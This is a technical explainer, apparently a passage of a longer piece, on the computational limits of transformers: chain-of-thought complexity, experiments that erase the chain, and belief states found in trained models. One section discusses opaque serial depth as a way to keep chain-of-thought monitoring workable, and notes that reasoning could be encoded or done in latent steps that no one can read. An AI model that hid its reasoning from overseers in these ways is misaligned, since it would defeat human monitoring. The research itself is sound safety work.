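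At full scale, Olmo Hybrid needed 49 percent fewer training tokens than the transformer Olmo 3 to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To check whether such savings are systematic, Merrill and colleagues trained models with up to about a billion parameters and fitted a formula for the loss. The formula includes a term, B/D^0.22, that shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. They estimate B at 83.7 for hybrids and 94.9 for transformers, and the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. By our calculation, a transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as a hybrid to make this term equally small.

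The hybrid's advantage in total loss is less certain. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the projected loss is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

The two large models differ in more than state tracking. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers replaced attention layers that could attend to only the latest 4,096 tokens. A recurrent state can carry information over any distance, so part of the benefit may come from longer reach rather than the ability to track permutations. The hybrid's lead was indeed clearest on long inputs. On RULER, a test of long-context skills, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens against 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method to extend their context.

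## What changes when the model writes out intermediate steps?

A language model makes one forward pass for each token it produces, and that token becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. Researchers call the tokens a model writes before its answer a **chain of thought**. A chain lets the number of serial steps grow with the input while the number of layers stays fixed.

### Writing down the running product

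Suppose the input is a list g₁, g₂, ..., gₙ of elements of A5, and the model may write n tokens before it answers. It can write the running products:

h₁ = g₁, h₂ = h₁g₂, h₃ = h₂g₃, ..., hₙ = hₙ₋₁gₙ

The model needs only two tokens to write hᵢ: the product it has just written, hᵢ₋₁, and the next input element, gᵢ. Attention copies gᵢ to the current position, and the feedforward network looks up the product of the two in a table of 3,600 rows. The lookups don't get harder as the list gets longer, and the last one gives the answer.

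Tracking a ball hidden under one of three cups works the same way. If the ball starts under cup 1 and the text is "swap 1 and 3, swap 2 and 3, swap 1 and 2", the model writes the ball's position after each swap, first 3, then 2, then 1.

The model has to find gᵢ, which is in a different place each time. It can count how many tokens it has written and look for the input position with that number, but attention produces averages instead of counts. If 3 of the 10 tokens so far meet some condition, attention returns 0.3, and if 3 of 20 do, it returns 0.15. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside a transformer. They pair each average with 1 divided by the number of tokens, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These vectors point in the same direction, so rescaling makes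 them identical. Two rescaled vectors are identical if and only if their counts are equal, so attention can search for the match.

### What each length of chain adds

Theorists treat the number of intermediate steps as a resource that may grow with the input length n. The table assumes a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision.

| Intermediate steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
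| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to n | every regular language, including the A5 word problem |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues proved the result for chains of logarithmic length, along with a version for constant precision, where the model stays in AC0. We can see why by counting the possible chains. With 60 kinds of token and log₂ n steps, there are 60^(log₂ n) chains, which is about n^5.9. A polynomial-size circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. With n steps there are 60ⁿ chains, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to check this way.

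For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal show how the model can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols in the cells of a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved. A machine that takes t steps therefore needs about t tokens. To simulate the next step, the model needs the symbol now under the machine's head. It adds up the moves to find the head's position, searches the chain for the last visit to that cell, and reads the symbol written then.

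A finite automaton takes one step per input token, so for an input of n tokens, n intermediate steps are enough for the model to recognize any regular language. Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another takes about n² steps by this method. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve every problem in P.

A transformer that writes polynomially many intermediate steps can solve only problems in P, because an ordinary computer can simulate it in polynomial time. For an input of n tokens and t steps, the simulation runs t passes over at most n + t tokens, which takes roughly (n + t)² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. By comparison, a padded transformer whose number of loops grows as a power of log n reaches only NC. A long chain of steps can also handle hidden Markov models with rational probabilities. Updating beliefs about the hidden state exactly takes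 polynomial time, so the model could write out each belief to as many digits as the prediction requires.

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation relies on some idealisations: average-hard attention, a mask that hides the current position from itself, and a slightly more general form of layer normalisation. Their upper bounds hold with or without these.

Li and colleagues take a different route to a similar result, proving that a model with T intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The chain lists the output of every gate in order, and on each pass the model looks up the two earlier values that feed the current gate. The model stores each number in a constant number of bits, and the length of its vectors grows only as log n. Without a chain, such a model can compute only functions in AC0, so it cannot track five shuffled cups. With a chain of linear length it can,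 and this gain at constant precision doesn't depend on any conjecture.

Li and colleagues put the circuit's wiring in the position codes, so each input length can have its own circuit, which makes the model non-uniform. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, object that these codes have to be designed for each problem, which makes the number of parameters grow faster than the running time of the computation. They also point out that converting other constructions with sharply focused attention to softmax attention requires very large parameter values, because the gaps between attention scores shrink as the text grows.

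Their own construction uses softmax attention and rounds both the vectors and the attention weights. Apart from small rounding errors, the residual stream contains only the values −1, 0 and 1, and the attention scores stay well separated. They estimate that bfloat16, a 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The length of the chain is again proportional to the machine's running time.

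Depth and width must both grow with the logarithm of the running time. This weakens the case for using a chain of intermediate steps to track the five cups, because a transformer of logarithmic depth can already do so in one pass. In this setting, the chain matters for computations that no tree of pairwise products can shorten.

### How short can the chain be?

Writing one token per update is slow, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shorter chain is not enough for some tasks. The result covers transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head attends to exactly one position. These transformers need no chain to recognize a regular language in AC0. For any other regular language, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length. The word problem of A5 is outside AC0, so it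 needs a linear chain, and the proof uses no unproved assumption.

The proof fixes some of the input tokens so that every vector in the model depends on only a bounded number of the tokens still free. Each token of the chain then depends on a bounded number of free tokens. If the chain is much shorter than the input, we can fix every token the chain depends on and still leave many others free. This determines the whole chain and the answer. But changing a single element of a list always changes its product, so the answer cannot be right for every choice of the free elements.

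This argument applies equally to Z60, the clock with 60 positions, which softmax attention can handle by counting, without a chain. The bound therefore comes from heads that attend to one position at a time, and it does not carry over to softmax attention. For transformers with logarithmic precision, the results above show only that a chain of logarithmic length is too short for A5 if TC0 differs from NC1. If each pass could act as any threshold circuit, a chain of n/log₂ n steps would be enough, because such a circuit can multiply log₂ n elements at once with a table of about n^5.9 rows.

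Trained models do not seem to achieve savings of this kind. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that recorded only every k-th running result. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3. In a similar experiment by He and colleagues on A5, skipping any of the running products left accuracy at the guessing rate, even though a small transformer can easily combine two or three elements in one pass.

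Parity is in TC0, so the circuit bounds don't imply that a transformer with logarithmic precision needs a chain of thought to compute it. Amiri and colleagues instead explain the benefit of a chain by the difficulty of training. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, and earlier work found that a transformer can represent such a sensitive function only with very finely tuned parameters, which training rarely finds on long inputs. With a chain, the model computes many small functions that each depend on a few tokens. Better performance with a chain is therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond what a fixed-depth transformer can represent.

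### Where the state is kept

In the chain for A5, the hidden state is written in the text, where the token hᵢ contains everything about the first i elements that affects the final product. In each pass, the model reads the latest state, applies one update and writes the result. Its layers therefore don't have to compute the state from the whole input, and a chain typed in by a person would work just as well.

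A single pass is still not an ideal predictor. In the occasional-reveal process, a signal appears after a run of shuffles, and the next token is the current arrangement. The model has one pass to find that arrangement, and the text since the last reveal contains only shuffles. Writing out running products first would produce a different text. Training on ordinary text imposes the same condition, because the text is fixed and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it.

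We could build a better predictor around the model by having it write a chain of intermediate steps after each signal, give the arrangement, and discard the chain before reading on. With enough steps, this procedure could predict the process ideally, but it would need up to one extra pass for every shuffle since the last reveal. The limit on what one pass can output would stay the same.

The theorems assume that the model chooses each token deterministically, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that in practice developers often sample from the model's output distribution. With sampling, the probability of a particular final answer is an average over all the chains the model might write, and no single pass computes this average.

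Some texts already include the intermediate steps. If a process printed the arrangement after every shuffle, the ideal predictor would need only the previous arrangement and the latest shuffle to predict each new arrangement. Worked solutions in mathematics and printed program traces are partly like this. The amount of serial work needed to predict a text depends on how many of these steps it includes.

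### Erasing the chain

He and colleagues ask what a trained model can still do if someone deletes its chain of thought. They prove three theorems, which all follow from the fact that a constant number of forward passes still forms a shallow circuit.

Suppose a model writes a full chain for a long list in A5, and we replace the chain with filler before the model answers. The passes that produced the chain no longer influence the answer, because the filler does not depend on the chain's contents. The answer now comes from a shallow procedure that adds filler and runs one pass. Its accuracy cannot exceed the task's average-case ceiling, which for sufficiently long lists in A5 is close to 1/60 if the slightly stronger form of the usual conjecture holds. The same limit applies however the model was trained, and also when the chain is replaced with random tokens or a restatement of the question.

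A shallow procedure also cannot write a good substitute for the model's chain. Let η be the total variation distance between the procedure's chains and the model's own, averaged over inputs. Replacing the model's chains with the procedure's lowers the model's accuracy by at most η. But a shallow procedure followed by one pass is still shallow, so the resulting accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for shallow procedures. Therefore η is at least the gap between the model's usual accuracy and that ceiling. For a model that always solves long lists in A5, the gap is about 59/60, where a distance of 1 would mean that the two kinds of chain never coincide. For the same reason, no training method can compress the chain to a constant number of steps and keep the accuracy.

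The pass that gives the answer is also shallow, so once the chain is complete, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it at least as accurately as the model does. In the running-product chain, the answer is the last token.

Checking some chains takes much less serial work than writing them. A circuit can test whether hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁gᵢ for all i at once and combine the results with a single AND gate. He et al. apply this to models that grade reasoning in one pass. Such a grader can check a chain if each step follows easily from earlier ones. If the chain gives only a conclusion, the grader would have to solve the problem itself.

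The theorems do not require that people can read the chain. The chain would work equally well if the model used a secret code to replace each of the 60 names for arrangements with another.

### What happened in the erasing experiments

He and colleagues trained small transformers to write out a chain of running products. On the group A5, these models answered correctly every time for lists of up to 128 elements. When they replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the guessing rate of 0.0167. Models that they trained further with reinforcement learning on lists of 32 elements scored 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and 0.014 to 0.019 without it.

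The paper describes this as exactly the predicted ceiling, but the ceiling doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy also fell to the guessing rate on Z60, whose ceiling is 1, and the ceiling for A5 is also still 1 at these lengths. More likely, these models had learned to copy the last product from the chain and had not been trained to compute it without one. The experiment shows that the content of the chain determined their answers, but it doesn't test whether another model of the same depth could compute the product without a chain.

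The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues posed the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt gave the result of every rotation from every orientation, so the model only had to look up one result after another. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B gave the right orientation in 62 percent of cases for lists of four rotations and 29 percent for lists of eight. With filler or no chain, no model answered more than 6 of 200 cases (3 percent) correctly at any length, while guessing would get about 3 of 200 right.

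Four rotations are far too few for the circuit limits to matter, and the models did equally badly on the two solvable groups, Z60 and A4 × Z5. So they evidently could not carry out even a short series of lookups from a long prompt in one pass. With the chain, their accuracy also fell, and every model scored at most 7.5 percent beyond eight rotations, so having room for enough steps does not guarantee that a model will take them correctly.

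He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Replacing the models' chains with filler lowered their accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 points on the 2025 AIME. Without their chains, the models still solved 13 to 33 percent of MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B solved the most.

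The losses show how much these particular models depend on what they write. We can't infer from them how much of the work a single pass could do in principle, because nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks.

With only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0% on the 2024 AIME. The part it kept already contained the answer in 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of cases. The close match suggests that the model solved problems mostly when it could copy an answer it had already written.

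Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, as we would also expect if the final pass locates the sentence that states the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, although the answer still appeared intact in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work needed to put the tokens back in order. But the models had probably never seen text this scrambled, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that unfamiliarity from the effect of the serial work.

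### Chains longer than those in training

The theorems on chain length show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether a model trained on short chains will continue correctly on longer ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. If the model writes its chain in a fixed, finite alphabet, they can guarantee such generalisation only for problems in TC0, the class that already limits a single pass.

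Their argument uses C-RASP, a small programming language for describing transformer computations. Its programs can count how often something has occurred, compare counts, and look back a fixed distance. Earlier work showed that, under an idealised model of learning, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program. In this idealisation, the learner sees every example up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. It chooses only from transformers whose operations depend only on relative positions and ignore distant ones.

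Kraus and colleagues extend the language to programs that write a chain of intermediate steps, and prove that a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the final answer of any such program. For a problem outside TC0, generalisation must therefore fail at infinitely many training lengths if test inputs can be long enough relative to the training inputs. Generalisation to modestly longer inputs might still succeed. The result also assumes the idealised learner, and real training may do better or worse.

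A chain of thought that counts does generalise in this framework. For parity on the input 1101, one program writes "even, odd, even, odd". It starts with "even" for zero 1s and alternates until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input, so the last token is the answer.

In the running-product chain for A5, when the model is about to write hᵢ, the element gᵢ is about n tokens back, where n is the length of the list. A distance learned on lists of 20 elements therefore points to the wrong position on lists of 40. The model can't search for gᵢ by its content either, because the same 60 tokens occur repeatedly.

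Signpost tokens solve this by giving each position in the input a unique label, such as a, b and c in the list "a g₁, b g₂, c g₃". The chain repeats each label before the matching product, so the model can find the next element by looking for the same label, however far away it is.

In a longer computation, a variable may change its value many times, and finding the latest entry is another operation that does not generalise well. Kraus and colleagues therefore have the chain record only changes, each with the old and the new value. If a variable has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, the model can determine by counting that its value is now 1. They prove that, with signposts and this notation, transformers can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that generalises to longer inputs, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time.

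The proof requires an unlimited supply of signposts. A real vocabulary is finite, so signposts let a chain generalise further, but only up to a limit. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch on parity, Boolean formulas and permutations did not generalise to longer chains written in ordinary formats. Adding signposts and records of changes improved generalisation, and similar adjustments to prompts also helped existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

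Another remedy is to keep the context short. Brösamle and Eckstein studied models that occasionally write a summary of their progress and continue from the summary alone. In their construction, the size of the model has to grow only with the logarithm of the memory a computation uses, instead of its running time. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. The models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with one continuous chain failed once the context grew too long. Making the models larger helped with long contexts, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, so a lack of numerical precision was not what limited the models on this task.

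### How much can a model compute without writing it down?

The circuit bounds describe how depth behaves as inputs grow, but they don't assign a number to an actual model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one called **opaque serial depth**, the length of the longest chain of operations a system can perform between one readable output and the next. The motivation is safety, because people can monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought only if the model has to write down its longer computations.

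Depth here is measured in operations on at most two numbers at a time, such as an addition or a multiplication. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n levels, so this depth grows slowly with the length of the text, while the depth of a TC0 circuit stays constant.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of at most 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The bound for the larger model is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds only 140 levels.

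These are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and finding the shallowest one is generally intractable. Most of the depth comes from the long sums in matrix multiplications. A depth of 11,662 therefore does not mean the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning in one pass.

An automatic version of the calculation gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth, but their example had only 28 layers and processed 512 tokens, so the mixture-of-experts design may not account for the whole difference.

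Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since made the definition more specific in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count an output as readable if it consists of tokens whose meanings the model learned in its initial training on human-made material, even if later training makes the text hard to follow. This lets developers calculate the depth before they train a model, but the measure cannot detect a chain of thought that has become unreadable.

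For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 262,144 tokens, this comes to 32 × (48 + 18 + 17) = 2,656. The figure isn't directly comparable with those for Gemma 3, because Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation.

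Sheffield and colleagues estimate that no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and that the maximum has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have added serial computation mainly through longer chains of thought. The depths of closed models are unknown, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

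Some designs increase depth. Repeating all the layers k times per token multiplies it by k. Recurrent layers that a parallel scan can handle, such as DeltaNet, increase it only moderately. The largest increase comes from latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. Depth then grows with every step, because the model writes nothing readable in between. With 1,000 latent steps, the 32-layer transformer above would have a depth of about 2.7 million. It could in principle follow five cups through 1,000 shuffles, one per step, and write down only the final arrangement.

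## Why are belief states found in trained transformers if exact tracking is limited?

Several research groups have found the belief states of an ideal predictor inside trained transformers. This seems to conflict with the result that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track certain hidden states at every input length. Whether they actually conflict depends on which processes the researchers used and how long their inputs were.

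### From vectors to beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained transformers with four layers, one attention head per layer and 64 numbers per position, on texts of at most 10 tokens. One of the processes that generated these texts, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own most likely token. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's most likely token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

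A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs produced by all possible texts form a fractal in this triangle, which is a distinctive pattern to look for. For every text, Shai and colleagues calculated the exact belief and recorded the vector in the residual stream. They then used linear regression to predict the beliefs from the vectors.

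The fractal appeared in the converted vectors of the last layer. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02 in a probability. The conversion has only 195 adjustable numbers for 88,572 possible texts of 1 to 10 tokens, so it could not memorise the answers. It worked about as well when the researchers fitted it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the best conversion mapped every vector to the middle of the triangle.

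In Mess3, every belief gives a different next-token distribution, so a model needs the equivalent of the belief to predict the next token well. A second process tests whether the model keeps more information than next-token prediction requires. This process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

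The distances between the model's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched the distances between next-token distributions much less well (0.31). But Shai and colleagues could not read the beliefs from any single layer, including the final one, and had to join the vectors of all the layers. The beliefs need not be readable from the final layer because its vector has to supply only the next token.

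A successful linear readout shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not how the model computed the belief or whether the prediction depends on it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test for a circuit that performs Bayesian updates. A failed readout is also inconclusive. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly, although its beliefs are not linearly readable.

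### Adding up evidence in parallel

Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once and adds up what it takes from them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single layer can do under this constraint. They proposed that attention computes

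approximate belief = prior + Σ (belief given only token s − prior), summed over all tokens s so far

Here "belief" refers to the current state, and the prior is the belief before any token arrives. Each token corrects the prior as if it were the only token in the input. An older token makes a smaller correction because the state has had more chances to change since then.

They tested this on versions of Mess3 with different probabilities. In one version, the process moves to each of the other states with probability x = 0.15 and emits its state's favourite token with probability 0.6. Suppose the text contains only the token "a", the favourite of state A. A single "a" raises the probability of A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. With each further token, this correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x = 0.55. We can compare the resulting sum with the exact belief:

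| Text | Probability of A from the sum | Exact probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| a a | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| a a a | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| a long run of a's | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum exaggerates repeated evidence because it can't account for the existing belief state. With the probabilities Shai and colleagues used, a long run of such evidence would bring the sum to about 3.8, but a probability can't exceed 1.

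The feedforward network has to correct the approximate beliefs that attention produces. In one-layer models, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the vectors after attention formed a fractal matching the approximate beliefs, while those after the feedforward network formed a different fractal matching the exact beliefs. The correction can therefore happen within the same layer.

The formula also predicts details of the attention head, and most of these predictions held. The vectors that attention adds up pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one corner for each kind of token. Attention weights hardly depended on which tokens the text contained, and they fell with distance at the predicted rate. One prediction failed. The token vectors at the first two positions pointed the opposite way, and the researchers could not explain why.

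A more demanding test uses processes with x above 1/3, where the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, the process leaves its state at every step, so an "a" is evidence for state A now, against it one step later, and for it again after that. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot reproduce this alternation. Models with one head did predict worse and represented the beliefs incompletely. In models with two heads, one head added corrections and the other subtracted them, and the model recovered the right geometry.

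This is good evidence for the mechanism in small models, though Piotrowski and colleagues describe the feedforward correction only as a non-linear warping. The formula also fit best when the favourite token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Their models had one layer and a context of at most 10 tokens, and they expect deeper models to behave in more complex ways.

The same sum would be useless for shuffled cups. If we know only one of the shuffles, the ball is equally likely to be under any cup, so every correction is zero. Unlike a Mess3 token, which is evidence about the state by itself, a shuffle is informative only in combination with all the others.

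### Why there is no contradiction

The circuit bounds don't prevent a transformer from tracking Mess3 approximately, because the influence of earlier tokens fades. If two predictors start with different beliefs and read the same tokens, each token shrinks the difference between their log odds to at most 0.895 times its previous size. From this we calculate that the last 50 tokens determine every probability to within 0.01, so a fixed number of layers can track Mess3 within this tolerance on texts of any length.

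In the three-bit process, the position in the cycle is never lost, so old tokens keep influencing the state. Each token is impossible in one of the five hidden states, so a sequence of tokens can permute at most four of them. Every group of permutations of four objects is solvable, so counters and overwritable memory are still enough to track the process at constant depth.

The texts were also too short to reveal a limit. Even in the hard group A5, the pairwise tree needs only four rounds for 10 elements, and the four-layer models that He and colleagues trained could track about 30. Finding a belief state at 10 tokens is therefore weak evidence about whether a transformer can track a hard process over 10,000.

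### How trained models follow permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a hard case by training models to compute the running product of 100 permutations of either three objects (the group S3) or five (S5). Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with 12 layers. A parallel scan of 100 permutations takes seven rounds, so the model had enough layers to perform the scan.

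They considered four possible methods: applying the permutations one at a time through the layers, a constant-depth calculation (known only for three objects), a parallel scan, and a scan combined with a separate parity calculation. To distinguish these methods, they changed the first permutation in a list, which changes the answer. They then ran the model on the altered list, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at the first t positions with those from its run on the original list.

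If the original answer returns, the overwritten positions still carried the information needed to produce it. In a scan, this information moves forward through the text by distances that double with each layer, so the researchers have to overwrite longer stretches at later layers to restore the answer. If the model instead applied one permutation per layer, the stretch would grow by only one position per layer.

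They also tried to read the current product from the vectors at each layer. If the model uses a scan, the product should be readable for lists about twice as long with each additional layer.

Some models passed both tests for a scan. Others first computed whether the product was even or odd, then used something like a scan to find the rest. In these models, certain attention heads in early layers put their attention weight on odd permutations, as they would if the model were counting them. Li and colleagues found no sign of the one-at-a-time method or the constant-depth calculation. They caution that the tests can rule out methods but can't prove that a model uses exactly the idealised scan.

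Both types of model were accurate up to about the training length, after which accuracy fell steeply. The models with a plain scan generally stayed accurate on somewhat longer lists. In the others, parity was still accurate at lengths where the full product was already wrong, so the two parts of the method failed separately.

Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different methods. Architecture and pretraining also mattered. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, while Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if pretrained and the parity method if not. Li and colleagues could also steer models toward the parity method by training them on parity first, and toward the plain scan by training them on artificial documents with recurring topics.

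These results agree with the circuit bounds, since a scan needs more rounds as the list grows. But the models also learned scans for three objects, where two stages of counting would work at any length. The scan needed only seven rounds and the models had 12 layers, so nothing in the training task favoured the constant-depth counting method. So a drop in accuracy beyond the training length is not a sign that no shallow circuit exists.

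The scan also makes belief states harder to find. A vector in a middle layer contains the product of a recent block of permutations rather than the arrangement of the objects. On a long list, a researcher who looks for the arrangement at that layer won't find it, even if the model gives the right answer.

### Beliefs that a model contains but may not use

An untrained network can also pass the readout test. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on 40-token texts from HMMs with four hidden states. The HMMs differed only in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. Every model came within about 0.03 bits per token of the ideal loss. The table gives the error (KL divergence) of a linear readout of the belief from three sources: the trained network, the same architecture with random weights, and a list of the last four tokens.

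| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference. The influence of older tokens fades quickly in these processes, so the last few tokens nearly determine the belief, and a random network preserves enough information about those tokens for a linear map to recover the belief. (Errors are small in the last row because the belief hardly changes.) An untrained network is therefore a necessary comparison, though this result doesn't overturn the earlier finding for Mess3, where the readout improved during training.

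Interventions give better evidence that a model uses a belief state. Abdullah X sorted the trained model's vectors into four clusters, then replaced a vector with one from another text. When the tokens revealed the state clearly, a replacement from a different cluster changed the prediction by 0.227 nats more than one from the same cluster. This gap fell to 0.072 nats for moderately clear tokens and 0.002 nats for the least clear. So the model's predictions depended on something like a discrete state mainly when the tokens made that state easy to identify.

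Pretrained language models face a harder task on such data, because they must learn the process from the prompt as well as infer its current state. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight models texts of up to 4,096 tokens from 75 HMMs, mostly with four hidden states. The models' predictions generally approached those of the ideal predictor as the text grew longer.

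None of these HMMs shuffles its states in the way that makes tracking the cups hard. In the settings where the hidden state has no random transitions, it never changes, so a predictor only has to count how often each token has occurred. In the others, the state changes randomly, so older tokens matter less.

Dai and colleagues then looked inside Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. The exact belief about a three-state HMM was almost perfectly readable from the second layer onwards. To test whether the model used such beliefs, they replaced vectors with those from a different text and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. On an HMM with noisy tokens and a slowly changing state, replacing the whole vector in the first three layers had no effect, even though the belief was readable there. This may be because later layers can still attend to the original tokens at other positions.

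In deeper layers, replacing only eight directions of the vector changed the prediction. Another model, OLMo-2-1B, also contained a readable belief, but replacing its vectors never had the expected effect. The model also predicted these processes less well.

A weighted combination of the last few tokens best described what drove Qwen's predictions overall. Dai and colleagues conclude that these models use finite-window approximations even where combining evidence over longer stretches would lower the loss. This is compatible with nearly ideal predictions on processes where older tokens add little information about the next one. Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on a single HMM, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor with an eight-token window.

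### Training a transformer to predict its own next vector

Ordinary training doesn't require a transformer to summarise the past in any one vector. *Next-Latent Prediction* adds this requirement. During training, a small second network takes the transformer's final vector at one position and the next token, and predicts the final vector at the next position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proves that if both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, the vector is a belief state. This is because the vector gives the probabilities of the next token and can be updated for each possible token, so repeating these two steps gives the probability of any future sequence.

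The paper tests this on A5 with two-layer transformers trained on lists of 12 elements. With or without the additional objective, the transformers failed on longer lists. A transformer trained directly on lists of 36 also failed. But the small second network, which updates its vector once per token, stayed more than 95 percent accurate on lists of up to 36 elements when it ran by itself after the first token. It had 2.62 million parameters, compared with 6.43 million in the transformer.

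The additional objective made the transformer more accurate within the 12 elements but didn't add layers. The second network could continue past 12 because it takes more steps on longer lists. The circuit theorem concerns unbounded lengths, so it doesn't directly explain the transformer's failure at 36 elements. A lack of depth is still a plausible explanation. Two rounds would be enough if each could multiply six elements at once, but a table for this has 60⁶ rows, about 47 billion, which is far beyond a network of this size.

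### Why a network may lack the ideal state

A network may lack the ideal state because no circuit of its depth and size can compute it, because such a circuit exists but training doesn't find it, or because representing the state would hardly lower the loss. Any of these can result in the same low accuracy, but each needs a different remedy.

Solvable processes help identify training failures. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that transformers with average-hard attention and logarithmic precision can track every finite-state solvable process. Because the construction needs no padding, it removes one doubt about whether ordinary transformers can express these solutions. But it uses eight layers for each cyclic group in the process, so it doesn't settle whether the four-layer models that failed on A4 × Z5 could have succeeded.

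The four levels of the paper's benchmark, StateBench, correspond to different ways a program can set a variable: writing a value once, overwriting it, changing it by a calculation such as x = x + 5, or copying a value from another variable. Only the last level includes problems that are not solvable.

Training can miss a solution that a network is able to express, in both transformers and recurrent networks. Transformers trained on StateBench failed to generalise to longer inputs even on the write-once level, which a fixed number of layers can clearly solve. On the hardest level, they failed even at the lengths they had trained on. Models with recurrent layers generalised fully on the first three levels but only to a limited extent on the fourth, even though some of these models can express every problem in it.

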